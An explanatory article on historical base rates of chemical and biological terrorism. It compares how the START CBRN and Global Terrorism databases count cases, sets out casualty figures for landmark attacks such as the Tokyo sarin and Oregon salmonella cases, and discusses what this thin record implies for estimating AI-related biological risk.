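# Historical base rates of biological and chemical terrorism and mass-casualty attacks

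## What a base rate is and what the record contains

Chemical and biological terrorism is the use of poisons or disease-causing organisms, by people acting outside any state's control, to harm others for a cause. It is a very small part of political violence, in which terrorists mostly use guns, fire and explosives. HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S* says that firearms figured in nearly 57 percent of such incidents in the United States from 2023 to 2025. Only a small number of plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material (CBRN, the grouping most databases use). The rare cases get so much attention because nerve agent in a crowded train can injure a thousand people in a morning, and a contagious pathogen could in principle start an epidemic.

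A base rate is how often attacks of a given kind have happened in the past. People usually start with it when they estimate how likely the next attack is, but it is harder to determine than it sounds.

### Events divided by exposure

A base rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, meaning the opportunity for those events to occur. Exposure can be measured in years, attempts, or people able to make an attempt. The past cases used in the calculation are called the reference class. Analysts can make different choices about which events to count and how to measure exposure.

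*Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes a database of ideologically motivated CBRN events that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles from public sources. It holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, ranging from early plots to completed attacks. Of these, 284 were attacks, meaning that somebody used an agent or tried to. In 65 of the attacks, the agent is known to have killed at least one person. Over the 35 years, this averages about 17 events, 8 attacks and slightly fewer than 2 fatal attacks a year, so the base rate varies about ninefold depending on which of these is counted.

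Of the 284 attacks, 65 killed at least one person, a rate of 23 percent per attack. Binder gives the rate as 31.3 percent, which does not match those counts. For 28 attacks, the number of people killed by the agent is unclear from the public record, so the true share could be as high as a third.

Nobody has counted the third denominator, the number of people capable of carrying out such an attack, but it can change a forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one expert biological attack succeeded in 35 years and that 10,000 people had the necessary skill throughout. The rate is then one attack per 35 years, or one per 350,000 capable-person-years. If a new tool raises the number of capable people to 100,000, the rate per year still implies one attack every 35 years, while the rate per capable person implies one every three and a half years. The second forecast assumes that the newcomers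 are as likely to attack as the original experts were, which may well be false. But the first also relies on an assumption, that the number of capable people stays constant.

The choice of reference class can change the base rate just as much. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, counted casualties in an earlier edition of the START database and found 59 people injured by biological agents between 1990 and 2020. The database begins in 1990, so it excludes the 751 people to whom a religious cult in Oregon gave food poisoning in 1984. Starting the count in 1980 would raise the number of injured more than thirteenfold because of that one case.

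### Chemicals, toxins and infections

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) catalogues cases since 1900, and Carus revised it up to the end of 2000. It uses the usual definitions, in which biological agents are organisms or the toxins they produce, and chemical agents are man-made poisons. Three differences between these classes affect how well anyone can count cases of each.

Counts of biological attacks are more incomplete than counts of chemical ones, partly because infections develop more slowly than poisonings. Most of the chemical agents in the record, such as chlorine, cyanide and sarin, act within minutes or hours. People fall ill near where they were exposed, and police start looking for a culprit the same day. Infections take days to show, and by then the victims have gone home and the illness looks like any other outbreak. Carus observes that virtually all bioterrorists have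 tried to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan only worked if nobody suspected intent. The first official account of the Oregon attack appeared thirteen years after it. The missing cases are probably small, since epidemiologists would investigate an unexplained outbreak with hundreds of deaths.

An attacker must also deliver the agent. A chemical or toxin harms only the people it reaches in a sufficient amount through air, food, drink or skin. Possession is therefore weak evidence of harm, and a database that counts a jar of poison in a kitchen and a gas release on a train as one event each gives equal weight to very different things.

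Smallpox and pneumonic plague spread from person to person, but anthrax does not. An attack with a contagious agent can eventually harm more people than it first exposed. No confirmed attack by a non-state actor has set off an epidemic in this way. The average harm per attack in any database therefore comes from attacks whose harm was limited by the number of people first exposed, and it is a poor guide to the harm from an attack that started an epidemic.

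A toxin such as ricin is biological in origin because it comes from a living organism, but it acts like a chemical because it cannot multiply or spread. The START database labels toxins separately, then classes each one as primarily biological or primarily chemical. By Binder's count, 51 percent of the biological events involved a toxin or a plan to use one, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used one. Classing all toxins as chemical would therefore remove about half of the biological record.

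### Terrorism, insurgency and crime

Carus counts as bioterrorism any threat or use of a biological agent for a political, religious, ecological or other ideological end. He deliberately omits the requirement, common in official definitions, that the perpetrator intend to intimidate a government or a society. That requirement would exclude the Oregon cult, which wanted to make local people too ill to vote in an election, not to frighten them. It might also exclude a group that saw mass death as the goal in itself. *Biological warfare, bioterrorism, and biocrime* (Jansen, Breeveld and colleagues, 2014) also defines bioterrorism by its ideological motive, and includes economic loss and social disruption among its aims, along with casualties and terror.

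Insurgency differs from terrorism mainly in its setting. An insurgent group is fighting a war against a state, often holds territory, and may use a chemical as a battlefield weapon. Binder finds that at least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43 percent, took place during an active insurgency, and he criticizes researchers for having lumped these together with terrorism for decades. Using START's full attack count to estimate the risk to a city at peace distorts the forecast, because almost half of the attacks in the numerator come from war zones.

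Crime covers the rest, with motives such as revenge, money, jealousy or a grudge against an employer. Carus could confirm that someone acquired and used a biological agent in 21 cases, of which criminals were responsible for 16 and terrorists for 5. START has begun a separate database of criminal CBRN events, which so far holds 71, most of them from 2014 to 2023. Binder reports that these events injured at least 3,180 people and killed 64. The ideological database covers 35 years and has eight times as many events, with at least 5,845 people injured and 546 killed.

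Sometimes nobody can tell which heading a case belongs under. Police arrested Thomas Lavy, an Arkansas survivalist, in 1995 for possessing ricin, and he killed himself before anyone established what he wanted it for.

Criminal cases belong in the reference class when the question is how hard it is to make people ill with a biological agent, because, as Carus points out, a poisoner with a private grudge faces much the same technical obstacles as a terrorist. Including them would distort an estimate of how many people want to kill strangers for a cause.

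### The landmark cases and the choice of threshold

Eight events, or in the case of Iraq a run of events, do most of the work in arguments about this record.

| Event | Agent class | Setting | Deaths | Injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonestown, Guyana, 1978 | Chemical (cyanide) | Cult murder-suicide | More than 900 | No reliable count |
| Tylenol, Chicago area, 1982 | Chemical (cyanide) | Crime, unsolved | 7 | None reported |
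| Oregon, 1984 | Infectious (salmonella) | Terrorism | 0 | 751 |
| Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Chemical (sarin) | Terrorism | 8 | 200 or more |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical (sarin) | Terrorism | 12 at first count, 13 or 14 later | More than 1,000 |
| Anthrax letters, US, 2001 | Infectious (anthrax) | Terrorism | 5 | 17 |
| Nanjing, China, 2002 | Chemical (rat poison) | Crime | About 40 | Hundreds |
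| Chlorine bombs, Iraq, 2007 | Chemical (chlorine) | Insurgency | Dozens, most from the blasts | Hundreds |

Some of these counts are better supported than others. Carus gives the Oregon figure, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the figure for the letters. For Tokyo, *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (1999) and NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, both report 12 dead, and NTI also reports the thousand injured; higher death tolls include victims who died years later. The Matsumoto numbers match those in *The History of Bioterrorism*, an article in the survivalist magazine Offgrid, which is a weak source, and they are the least reliable of the Japanese figures. The figures for Jonestown, Tylenol, Nanjing and Iraq are commonly reported totals, rounded. In Iraq the bomb and the gas struck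 together, so any division of the casualties between them is rough.

The table includes no toxins, although toxins make up half of the biological entries in START's database. The poison in the Nanjing case was tetramine, a rodenticide now banned in most of the world. *Tetramine poisoning in China* describes it as apparently among the chemicals most widely used for homicide in that country, but notes that definitive data do not exist. Without such data, there is no usable base rate for tetramine homicides in China.

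Whether mass-casualty bioterrorism has never, or almost never, happened, as people often say, depends on the casualty threshold. Another START dataset, which HSToday reports on, sets the threshold at four victims, and the anthrax letters easily exceed it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises two American state laws on AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, as defining catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or by a billion dollars of damage. The Oregon attack falls just short of that casualty threshold if a hospital stay is taken as the sign of serious injury, since about 45 of the 751 victims went to hospital.

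Here, a mass-casualty attack is one that kills or injures at least 100 people. The biological attack in Oregon meets this definition, although nobody died in it. If the threshold is instead 100 deaths, no biological case in the table qualifies, and Jonestown is the only chemical case that does. Jonestown is an odd model for an attack on strangers, because a cult killed its own members in an isolated settlement.

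No confirmed biological attack by a non-state actor has killed 100 people. Carus found several reports that Polish resistance groups used biological agents against German forces early in the Second World War, and at least one Polish official claimed 200 German dead, but nobody has confirmed this.

### What an empty column can mean

Anterola and colleagues write the risk from biological attack as a product:

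$$\text{Risk} = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times H$$

Here *N* is the number of attacks tried in a year, *P* the chance that one succeeds, and *H* the harm if it does. They call the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks "effectively zero in the modern era". A product close to zero does not show which factor is small. Perhaps hardly anybody tries, or perhaps people try and fail. The distinction matters little for estimating next year's figure if we expect nothing to change, but it matters a great deal if we think one of the factors is about to rise.

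*Going Viral*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, similarly treats threat as intent combined with capability. It calls the empirical record "relatively meager". There is some evidence that both intent and capability are scarce. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, found few instances in which terrorists set out to cause mass casualties with biological agents, and no public reporting that any current group could do it. It also warned that do-it-yourself biology may make lone attackers more dangerous.

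People draw opposite conclusions from much the same thin record. An article published in War on the Rocks after the COVID-19 pandemic called the prospect of mass-casualty biological attacks, by states or terrorists, "unrealistic". Anterola and colleagues conclude that no estimate of biological risk from AI can be checked against outcomes, because there are none. The dispute is over whether the near-absence of such attacks can serve as a prior (the probability assigned before seeing new evidence) for a world in which AI systems help people with biology and chemistry. It can if attacks have been rare because few people want to cause mass death by these means. If they have been rare mainly because the work is difficult, the low count reflects barriers that AI may lower.

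## How incident databases decide what counts

Most of the figures in this debate come from a handful of databases. Every entry began as a newspaper story, a court file or a government report that a researcher judged credible. With so few cases, those judgments have a large effect on the totals. Two death counts drawn from START's database, published less than two years apart, differ by more than 400.

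START began building its Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, originally called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), in about 2010. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) described it as forthcoming after four years of development. According to START's project web page, *CBRN*, the researchers built a new database because older datasets were too narrow or recorded too few details, their compilers made little effort to check that events had happened, and most treated all sources as equally reliable.

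### From a news report to an entry

*Speaking Truth to Sources* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2016) explains how START checks a report. A coder gathers only public material about the event, mostly news stories, with some court documents and government reports. START does not interview investigators. The coder rates each source for objectivity and competence. Author and publisher share a rating, so a careful reporter at a propaganda outlet gets the outlet's low rating. No authoritative ranking of the world's news outlets exists, so the coders consulted regional experts and kept their own running list.

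The coder then counts the independent sources, leaving out any with a low rating on either scale. Two articles from the same outlet count as one source, and two outlets with the same bias do not count as independent. The result is a validity score for the event, with a maximum of 3. Of the first 449 events, which covered 1990 to 2010, 223 scored 3, so about half had weaker support. The coders marked 42 percent of their 3,290 sources "inherited" or "not obtained" instead of giving an objectivity rating.

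Sometimes the sources agree but it is still unclear what happened. Ackerman and Pinson mention a case in which everyone, including the authorities, accepted that dozens of people had died of a disease, but nobody could tell whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate. Coders record that kind of doubt separately, and they flag any detail that has no second source or that the sources disagree on. For 152 of the 449 events, no second source confirmed the event type, the field that distinguishes a plot from an attack.

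These scores can change an analyst's results. When Ackerman and Pinson kept only the events with the top score, the share of perpetrators whom police had caught changed by 13 percentage points. They assume that most errors in this field come from sensational reports of attacks that never happened, and their procedure is good at catching those. They acknowledge that they don't address the opposite error, genuine cases missing from the database. A strict filter probably makes that error worse, since an attack in a district with one newspaper is unlikely to score 3.

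An event must also meet three criteria, which Tin and colleagues set out:

- Somebody must have acted on purpose, so an accidental leak at a factory does not count.
- The event must involve violence, a plan for violence or a threat of it, and violence against property is enough.
- The perpetrator must be independent of any state. A group may take materials or training from a government and still qualify, as long as the government does not direct its operations.

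START also excludes purely criminal cases, a rule that takes more judgement than the other three. Binder says that four of the five toxin attacks on the US president since 2012 were clearly criminal, so START left them out. The database still includes 43 events labelled "criminal", because something about the target or context suggested an ideological motive, and another 60 whose ideology is unknown. Together these two groups account for 57 of the 284 attacks, so about a fifth of the attacks have no firmly established ideological motive.

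START's database mostly excludes hoaxes. Ackerman and Pinson list seven stages that an event can reach, from a plot, through acquiring an agent and building a weapon, to using it. The only stage for threats is "threat with possession". Someone who posts flour in an envelope and calls it anthrax possesses no agent, so the hoax doesn't fit any stage. Excluding hoaxes is sensible, because the 2001 anthrax letters set off so many white-powder hoaxes that they would outnumber all other events. But it also means that nobody can use START's totals to estimate how often a threat turns out to be real.

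Coders record the agent that the perpetrator intended to use, which may differ from the one he got. Tin and colleagues give the example of a plotter who wants hydrogen cyanide, a gas, but ends up with potassium cyanide, a solid. The event would be coded as hydrogen cyanide. This makes the database more useful for studying what terrorists want than what they can do. The edition that Tin and colleagues used has 20 events under sarin and 14 under VX, another nerve agent, but some of the groups involved may never have had a nerve agent. For 157 of the 434 chemical events, the agent is listed only as an unknown poison or an unknown chemical.

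### The Global Terrorism Database, Carus and Monterey

START also runs the much larger Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which covers terrorism with any weapon. START says it holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. People who study chemical terrorism filter it by weapon. In *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025) found 353 chemical incidents this way. They say an incident must meet at least two of three conditions to be included: the perpetrators have a political, economic, religious or social goal, they intend to coerce or intimidate, and the act falls outside legitimate warfare. Since two are enough, an insurgent attack on soldiers can qualify, and military targets make up about 11 percent of the 353 incidents.

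The GTD omits plots that nobody tried to carry out. If police arrest a cell that has made ricin but not yet used it, START can enter the case in its CBRN database but not in the GTD. The GTD does include failed attempts. Castro-Delgado and colleagues write that it omits them, but they also find that about 22 percent of their incidents were unsuccessful.

According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2019), a private security agency, the Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, gathered the GTD's original incidents, which date from 1970 to 1997. Later incidents were collected by others, so a jump or dip in the late 1990s may reflect the change of collector. START rates the GTD's information on a four-point scale but, as Ackerman and Pinson point out, does not publish the ratings, so outsiders cannot use them to exclude doubtful entries.

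The two START databases can differ sharply in how many attacks they record for the same group. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, and Binder counts all of them. These are probably the nearly two dozen chemical attacks that researchers attribute to the East Turkestan Liberation Organization. The GTD lists one attack by that organisation.

Carus's survey covers only biological cases, but it includes crimes and allegations he could not prove. He marked which cases he could confirm, so readers can apply a stricter test. The Monterey chronologies, which researchers at the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California began publishing in the late 1990s, covered all four CBRN categories and listed terrorism, crime and hoaxes together. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* drew on that collection. Researchers need to remove the crimes and hoaxes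 from a Monterey total before comparing it with a START total.

| Dataset | Period | Agents | Purely criminal cases | Plots short of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START CBRN events | 1990 to mid-2024 | All CBRN | Left out, with some exceptions | Included |
| GTD | 1970 to 2021 in the study above | Any weapon | Left out | Left out |
| Carus | 1900 to 2000 | Biological, including toxins | Included | Included |
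| Monterey | 1900 to the early 2000s | All CBRN | Included | Included |

### Why one count has 980 deaths and another 546

Tin and colleagues counted 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries in START's CBRN database from 1990 to 2020. Binder used a later edition, which runs to 2024, and reports 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries. Binder's death count is 434 lower even though the later edition covers more years.

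The two totals most likely differ because they come from different columns. Tin and colleagues used a field called "total fatalities", which would include anyone who died in the attack from any cause. Binder counts only people known to have died from CBRN effects. If a truck bomb carrying chlorine kills 20 people, including two killed by the gas, the event adds 20 to Tin's total and two to Binder's.

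The missing data also suggest that the two death counts measure different things. Tin and colleagues found few gaps in the fields they used, whereas Binder has no count of deaths from the agent for 28 attacks. We should expect this if Tin and colleagues used a column for all deaths, which reporters usually learn, and Binder used one for deaths from the agent, which may take an autopsy to establish.

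Other explanations fit the figures poorly. Tin and colleagues counted events with several agents more than once, but this barely affects the death count. Their chemical and biological deaths add up to 984, only four more than the overall total. START does not seem to have deleted a large batch of events either. Japan, Afghanistan, China and Israel have exactly the same number of events in both editions, and most other countries in the top ten have slightly more in the later one. However, the published totals cannot rule out that START revised the casualty figures for individual events.

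Cambodia would be a good place to check. Tin and colleagues report 12 deaths per event there, which implies roughly 230 deaths from 19 events, nearly a quarter of their worldwide total. (They print 22 events, but the percentage beside that figure fits 19, which is also Binder's number.) Cambodia had an active insurgency, so some of those people may well have died from bullets or shells. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* offers the full data on request, so readers can settle the question by comparing the two columns event by event.

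546 is the better figure for the harm done by the agents themselves, but it is a minimum, because some of the deaths Binder could not attribute were presumably due to the agent. If the explanation above is right, the true number for the recorded attacks is probably between 546 and 980.

### Percentages that are easy to misread

The "Success %" column in Binder's table of ideologies is the number of attacks divided by the number of events. It shows how often a recorded event reached an attempt, whether or not the attempt harmed anyone. The figure is 100 percent for anti-abortion extremists (22 attacks in 22 events) and 9.1 percent for right-wing extremists (2 in 22). This difference doesn't measure capability, because police may catch right-wing plotters early, or anti-abortion plots that never reached an attempt may have gone unnoticed.

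For the whole database, the same calculation gives 48 percent. Castro-Delgado and colleagues report that 77.84 percent of chemical incidents in the GTD succeeded. The two figures are compatible because the GTD excludes plots, which make up half of START's events, and counts an attack as a success if it took effect. Castro-Delgado and colleagues also write in their discussion that over 90 percent of incidents succeeded, which does not match their results.

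Binder's figure of 31.3 percent for fatal attacks does not match his count of 65 in 284, and this error is harder to correct. In the same sentence he gives 159 attacks with injuries as 56 percent, which is correct for 284, so the denominator looks right and the error must be in the 65 or the 31.3. If the percentage is correct, there were 89 fatal attacks. The report does not show which figure is wrong. The count is the safer choice, since people usually calculate percentages from counts, but anyone who needs the number for a forecast should get it from the raw data.

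Tin and colleagues make a similar slip when they give 2.22 deaths "per attack" for chemical agents. They divided 965 deaths by 434 chemical events, many of which were plots that hurt nobody. By Binder's percentages, about 237 events were chemical attacks or attempts. Dividing by 237 gives about four deaths per attack, though this figure still includes any deaths caused by blasts.

The casualty figures in Castro-Delgado and colleagues need the most care because those in the text and the table contradict each other. In the text, they report 44 deaths and 996 injuries across all 353 incidents. Their table lists the highest toll in a single incident for each of ten classes of agent, including one incident that killed 200 people and another that injured 5,500. Those maximums alone add up to 459 deaths and 8,457 injuries.

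The same table has a column of "means" that seems to hold the share of incidents in which anyone died. For agents that nobody could classify, it lists a mean of 0.47 deaths and a maximum of 200, while the text gives 47.06 percent for the same class. The 0.47 cannot be a mean, because a class that includes an incident with 200 deaths could average that few only if it had at least 425 incidents, and the whole study has 353. The "mortality" of 18.18 percent for nerve agents and organophosphates (a chemical family that includes many pesticides) therefore means that somebody died in 18 percent of the incidents, not that 18 percent of the victims died.

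The 44 deaths may come from the same confusion. If 44 is the number of incidents with at least one death, it would be about 12 percent of the 353 incidents, which fits the shares for the individual agents. That guess does not explain the 996 injuries, however. The incident count is still usable, but casualty figures should come from the GTD.

### Missing cases and old data

The United States has 125 of START's 593 CBRN events, more than any other country. Binder attributes a similar American excess in START's data on individual perpetrators mainly to the openness of US courts, and the event data suggest that he is right. Only 49 of the 125 American events were attacks, and the other 76 were plots that stopped earlier. In Iraq 42 of 52 events were attacks, and in China 23 of 24. Differences in disclosure are a likelier explanation than greater determination among Chinese plotters, since a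 foiled plot in the United States probably leads to a public indictment, while in many other places only an actual attack makes the news. Estimates of how often plots fail will therefore differ greatly between countries.

Missing casualty data also lowers the totals. Besides the 28 attacks with an unclear number of deaths, there are 38 for which Binder could not count the injured. A criminal group released chloropicrin, an irritant fumigant, in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017, and even a long trial did not establish how many people were hurt.

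No database can include an attempt that nobody noticed. Binder thinks many attackers who used bombs or guns may have looked into poisons first and given up, though he has no proof. If so, more people have considered poisons than the record suggests, and a smaller share of them went on to attack with poison.

Other cases come to light late. Binder and Ackerman (2019) reported 517 events for 1990 to 2017 in *Pick Your POICN*, and the edition that Tin and colleagues used had 565 for 1990 to 2020. Binder says that no year after 2017 had more than ten events, so the three extra years can account for at most 30 of the 48 additions. At least 18 must be older events that START found later. Any edition will therefore undercount its most recent years.

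START collected events only up to June 2024, so the last year in the database covers only six months. In January 2026, START still listed the last update as 31 December 2024. A November 2025 paper by Castro-Delgado and colleagues uses GTD data that stop in 2021. Carus's survey ends in 2000, and the Monterey chronologies are now only of historical interest. None of these sources can show whether attacks have become more common since capable AI systems came into wide use, because they have little or no data from that period.

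## How often attacks happen and how many people they harm

START's database records 284 attacks over 35 years, which killed 546 people and injured 5,845. That averages about 16 deaths and 167 injuries a year, or 1.9 deaths and 21 injuries per attack. Very few of the attacks, and not many of the years, had tolls close to these averages.

### Chemical and biological shares

About 237 of the attacks in Binder's count, or 83.5 percent, used chemicals. Another 28 used biological agents, an average of 0.8 a year. Radiological attacks are rarer still, and the last was in 2009.

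People plan biological attacks much more often than they attempt them. By Binder's percentages, about 132 of the 593 events involved a biological agent, and only 28 of these (21 percent) reached an attempt, compared with 52 percent of chemical events. Part of the gap comes from how START counts events. In 51 events the perpetrators looked into both kinds of agent, and if a group considered both but used chlorine, START counts a biological event but no biological attack. But even if we drop all 51 from the biological events and keep all 28 attacks, the share only rises to 35 percent.

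The GTD gives a similar rate of biological attacks over a longer period, about two every three years. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) reports 31 attacks between 1970 and 2018, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. Another year of data brings the count to 33 but adds no casualties.

The number of separate attackers is probably well below 33. Twenty of the 31 cases involved actual or suspected anthrax, but nobody has identified anything like 20 anthrax attackers. Most likely, the GTD lists letters to different addresses as separate attacks, and some of the suspected anthrax was something else. Ricin appears in only 3 of the 31 cases, although it is the most common biological agent in START's database, with 51 of the 123 biological events up to 2020. Because the GTD leaves out plots, this difference suggests that terrorists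 plan to use ricin far more often than they use it.

Other lists give rates of similar magnitude. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on a 2015 risk assessment that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and 24 biocrimes from 1990 to 2015, or about one of each a year. Other estimates range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Different counting rules probably explain much of that tenfold spread, because many of the listed incidents are hoaxes or threats. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, the anthrax letters, killed anyone.

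In its calculations, the paper assumes one incident a year with up to tens of deaths. The frequency is reasonable, but the death toll makes sense only as an upper limit, because Tin and colleagues found 19 deaths over 31 years in the biological events in START's data, or about 0.6 deaths a year.

### Deaths and injuries per attack

At least 191 of START's 284 attacks (about two thirds) killed nobody with the agent. Another 65 were fatal, killing an average of 8.4 people each, and the death count for the remaining 28 is unclear. The median attack killed no one, even if the higher count of 89 fatal attacks is correct. Injuries were more common, occurring in 159 attacks (56 percent).

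The injury average depends heavily on the Tokyo subway attack, for which the two databases record very different totals. The GTD lists 5,500 injuries. START's figure must be much lower, based on the country totals that Tin and colleagues published. Of the ten countries they list, Iraq had the most injuries per event, at 46.74. Japan had 40 events, so its injuries from all of them, including Tokyo and Matsumoto, must total less than about 1,870. START's coders probably used a number close to 1,000, which is roughly what NTI reports. The GTD's 5,500 is close to the number of people usually said to have sought medical help, many of whom showed no sign of nerve-agent poisoning. Castro-Delgado and colleagues give 7 deaths and 500 injuries for Tokyo in their text, although their table has the GTD's 5,500.

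The table below shows how much one case can change the average. For START, the last column uses a range for Tokyo, from 1,000 injuries to the ceiling of 1,870.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attacks a year | Deaths per attack | Injuries per attack | Injuries per attack without the largest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START, all CBRN, 1990 to mid-2024 | 284 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21 | 14 to 17 (Tokyo) |
| GTD, chemical, 1970 to 2018 | 347 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 39 | 23 (Tokyo) |
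| GTD, biological, 1970 to 2018 | 31 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 26 | About 2 (Oregon) |

Removing the Tokyo attack barely changes the deaths per attack in either database, because its 12 to 14 deaths are a small part of the total. The biological row changes the most, because the Oregon salmonella attack caused 751 of the 806 injuries. All other biological attacks in the 49 years caused 55.

These two attacks also account for most of the difference between the databases' injury totals, which are 14,167 in the GTD up to 2018 and 7,649 in START up to 2020. If START records 1,000 injuries for Tokyo, the difference in how the databases count that attack accounts for 4,500 of the gap of about 6,500. Oregon, which happened before START's data begin, accounts for another 751.

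Deaths are nearly as concentrated in a few attacks. Castro-Delgado and colleagues' table lists ten maximum death tolls for single attacks, which add up to 459 deaths. Tin, Granholm and colleagues counted 921 deaths in a nearly identical set of GTD attacks, so ten or fewer of the roughly 350 attacks caused about half of the deaths.

The deadliest chemical attack in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) killed 200 people with an agent that could not be classified. The next three killed 65 people with tear gas, 60 with a nerve agent or organophosphate, and 36 with chlorine. Excluding the deadliest attack lowers the GTD's average from 2.7 deaths per chemical attack to 2.1.

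Castro-Delgado and colleagues give neither a name nor a date for the 200-death entry. It is too small to be Jonestown. It may have happened before 1990, in which case START's data would not include it. If it happened later, its deaths could be among the roughly 230 that START's data imply for Cambodia, or among the 443 in the 55 countries outside START's top ten. Those 55 countries had only 1,037 injuries, a far higher ratio of deaths to injuries than in the top ten. I would not rely on these guesses without checking the raw data. There is also reason to doubt that a chemical killed all 200 people, since nobody could identify the chemical. The 65 deaths attributed to tear gas are also doubtful, because tear gas seldom kills on its own.

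In START's database, Tokyo is probably the largest attack by number of injured. The published summaries do not identify the deadliest one.

The same table from Castro-Delgado and colleagues gives a minimum for the number of mass-casualty attacks. In six of the ten classes, the largest incident injured more than 100 people, so there were at least six mass-casualty chemical attacks in 52 years, or about one every nine years. The real number is higher because the table shows only the largest incident in each class. For example, it omits Matsumoto, which is in the same class as Tokyo. Oregon is the only biological attack in the GTD that could qualify, since the others injured 55 people in total.

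### How the numbers have changed over time

The number of events recorded by START rose sharply in the early 1990s and has mostly declined since about 2000, with exceptions mainly in 2005 and from 2014 to 2017. START has recorded ten or fewer events in each year after 2017, and it would have to find many more cases from those years to reverse the decline.

Attacks account for most of the sharp rises and falls, while the number of plots that stopped short of an attempt varies less. Binder traces three surges in attacks to three groups:

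- Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, was behind the surge in the early 1990s.
- Al-Qaeda in Iraq was behind the one in 2007.
- Its successor, Islamic State, was behind the one from 2014 to 2017.

A smaller surge occurred in 2010, when nine of the year's 12 attacks took place in Afghanistan. Since 2021, every attack in the database has been in Russia or Ukraine.

The average of 8 attacks a year combines years when a capable group had taken up chemical weapons and used them repeatedly, usually in a war, with years when no group had. For a country at peace, the years without such a group are a better guide to next year, unless there are signs that a new group has started. Using the average also assumes that the attacks were independent, but many resulted from the same few decisions.

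Biological attacks have also become less frequent, and all those recorded since 2011 used toxins. A forecast based on all 28 biological attacks therefore relies partly on attacks with other biological agents, which have not appeared in the record for more than a decade.

Chemical incidents in the GTD follow a quite different pattern. Castro-Delgado and colleagues find peaks in 1978, 1995, 1998 and 2003, then a climb from 2011 to a high of 32 incidents in 2016. The number had fallen to between 3 and 5 a year by 2020 and 2021.

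The paper fits a rising straight line to the years up to 2015 and a falling one to the years 2016 to 2021. The rising line is statistically significant but explains only about 39 percent of the variation between years. The falling line fits much better, but it has only six points and starts at the highest year in the series, and a line that starts at a peak will nearly always slope downward. The 95 percent interval for the average yearly fall runs from −2 to 13 incidents, so it includes the possibility of no fall. I think the decline is real, because incidents dropped from 32 to 5 or fewer, but the regression adds little to the raw counts.

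The GTD shows a rise until 2016, while START's series shows a decline since 2000, partly because they begin in different decades. The GTD's series begins in 1970, when there were few incidents, so it starts from a low level. START's begins in 1990, just before Aum Shinrikyo's attacks. START's series also includes plots, which increased until 2005 and then dropped sharply, so it peaks earlier.

The GTD also seems to count more attacks in Afghanistan. Tin, Granholm and colleagues found the Taliban implicated in 40 of the GTD's chemical attacks up to 2018, while START's data, which run to 2024, include only 19 attacks in Afghanistan by anyone. Most of the extra attacks probably date from the 2000s and 2010s, which would raise the GTD's counts for later years relative to START's.

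Both databases show a surge in the mid-2010s and far fewer cases afterwards. In the GTD, 49 percent of chemical incidents in the Middle East and North Africa since 1970 took place in 2016 and 2017, which is consistent with START's account of a surge by Islamic State. The mid-2010s surge was larger than the activity of the 1990s and early 2000s in one database but not in the other.

### Compared with conventional terrorism

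Terrorism as a whole peaked at about the same time. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), an annual ranking of countries by the impact of terrorism, deaths reached 10,882 in 2015 and fell to 5,582 in 2025. The 2025 figure is the lowest in the index's data, which begin in 2007, but it still comes to about 15 deaths a day, which is about as many as CBRN agents have killed in an average year since 1990.

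These attacks are also a small share of all attacks. The index counts 2,944 attacks in 2025, and START's average of 8 a year is about 0.3 percent of that. Tin, Granholm and colleagues found that CBRN attacks made up less than 0.3 percent of all attacks in the GTD.

CBRN attacks have not been deadlier than other attacks on average. Dividing the index's 5,582 deaths by its 2,944 attacks gives 1.9 deaths per attack, the same as START's average for CBRN. (The Institute prints 1.8, apparently because it rounded down.) In 2024 the figure was 2.1. Tin, Granholm and colleagues call CBRN attacks "high-impact", which suits the injuries better than the deaths, since their data include about 15 people injured for each one killed.

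The deadliest terrorist attacks so far have mostly been conventional too. This matters because most people worry about the worst cases with chemical and biological weapons, and an average can hide a difference in those cases. One terrorist attack killed more than 100 people in 2025, five did in 2024, and the deadliest attack of 2023 killed over 1,100. In the GTD's 52 years of chemical incidents, no attack with an identified class of chemical killed more than 65.

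These comparisons are rough. The index uses TerrorismTracker, a database run by the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly, which has its own inclusion rules. It also compares recent years of conventional terrorism with a 35-year average for CBRN. Neither problem is likely to matter much for total deaths, where the gap is more than three-hundredfold, but small differences in deaths per attack mean very little.

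The comparison also depends heavily on location. Only about one percent of deaths from terrorism in 2025 were in countries without an armed conflict. Terrorists killed 57 people in Western countries that year, 280 percent more than in 2024, which implies about 15 deaths in 2024. The sarin attack in Tokyo killed 12 to 14 people, nearly as many as all terrorist attacks in the West in 2024.

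## Biological attacks that made people ill

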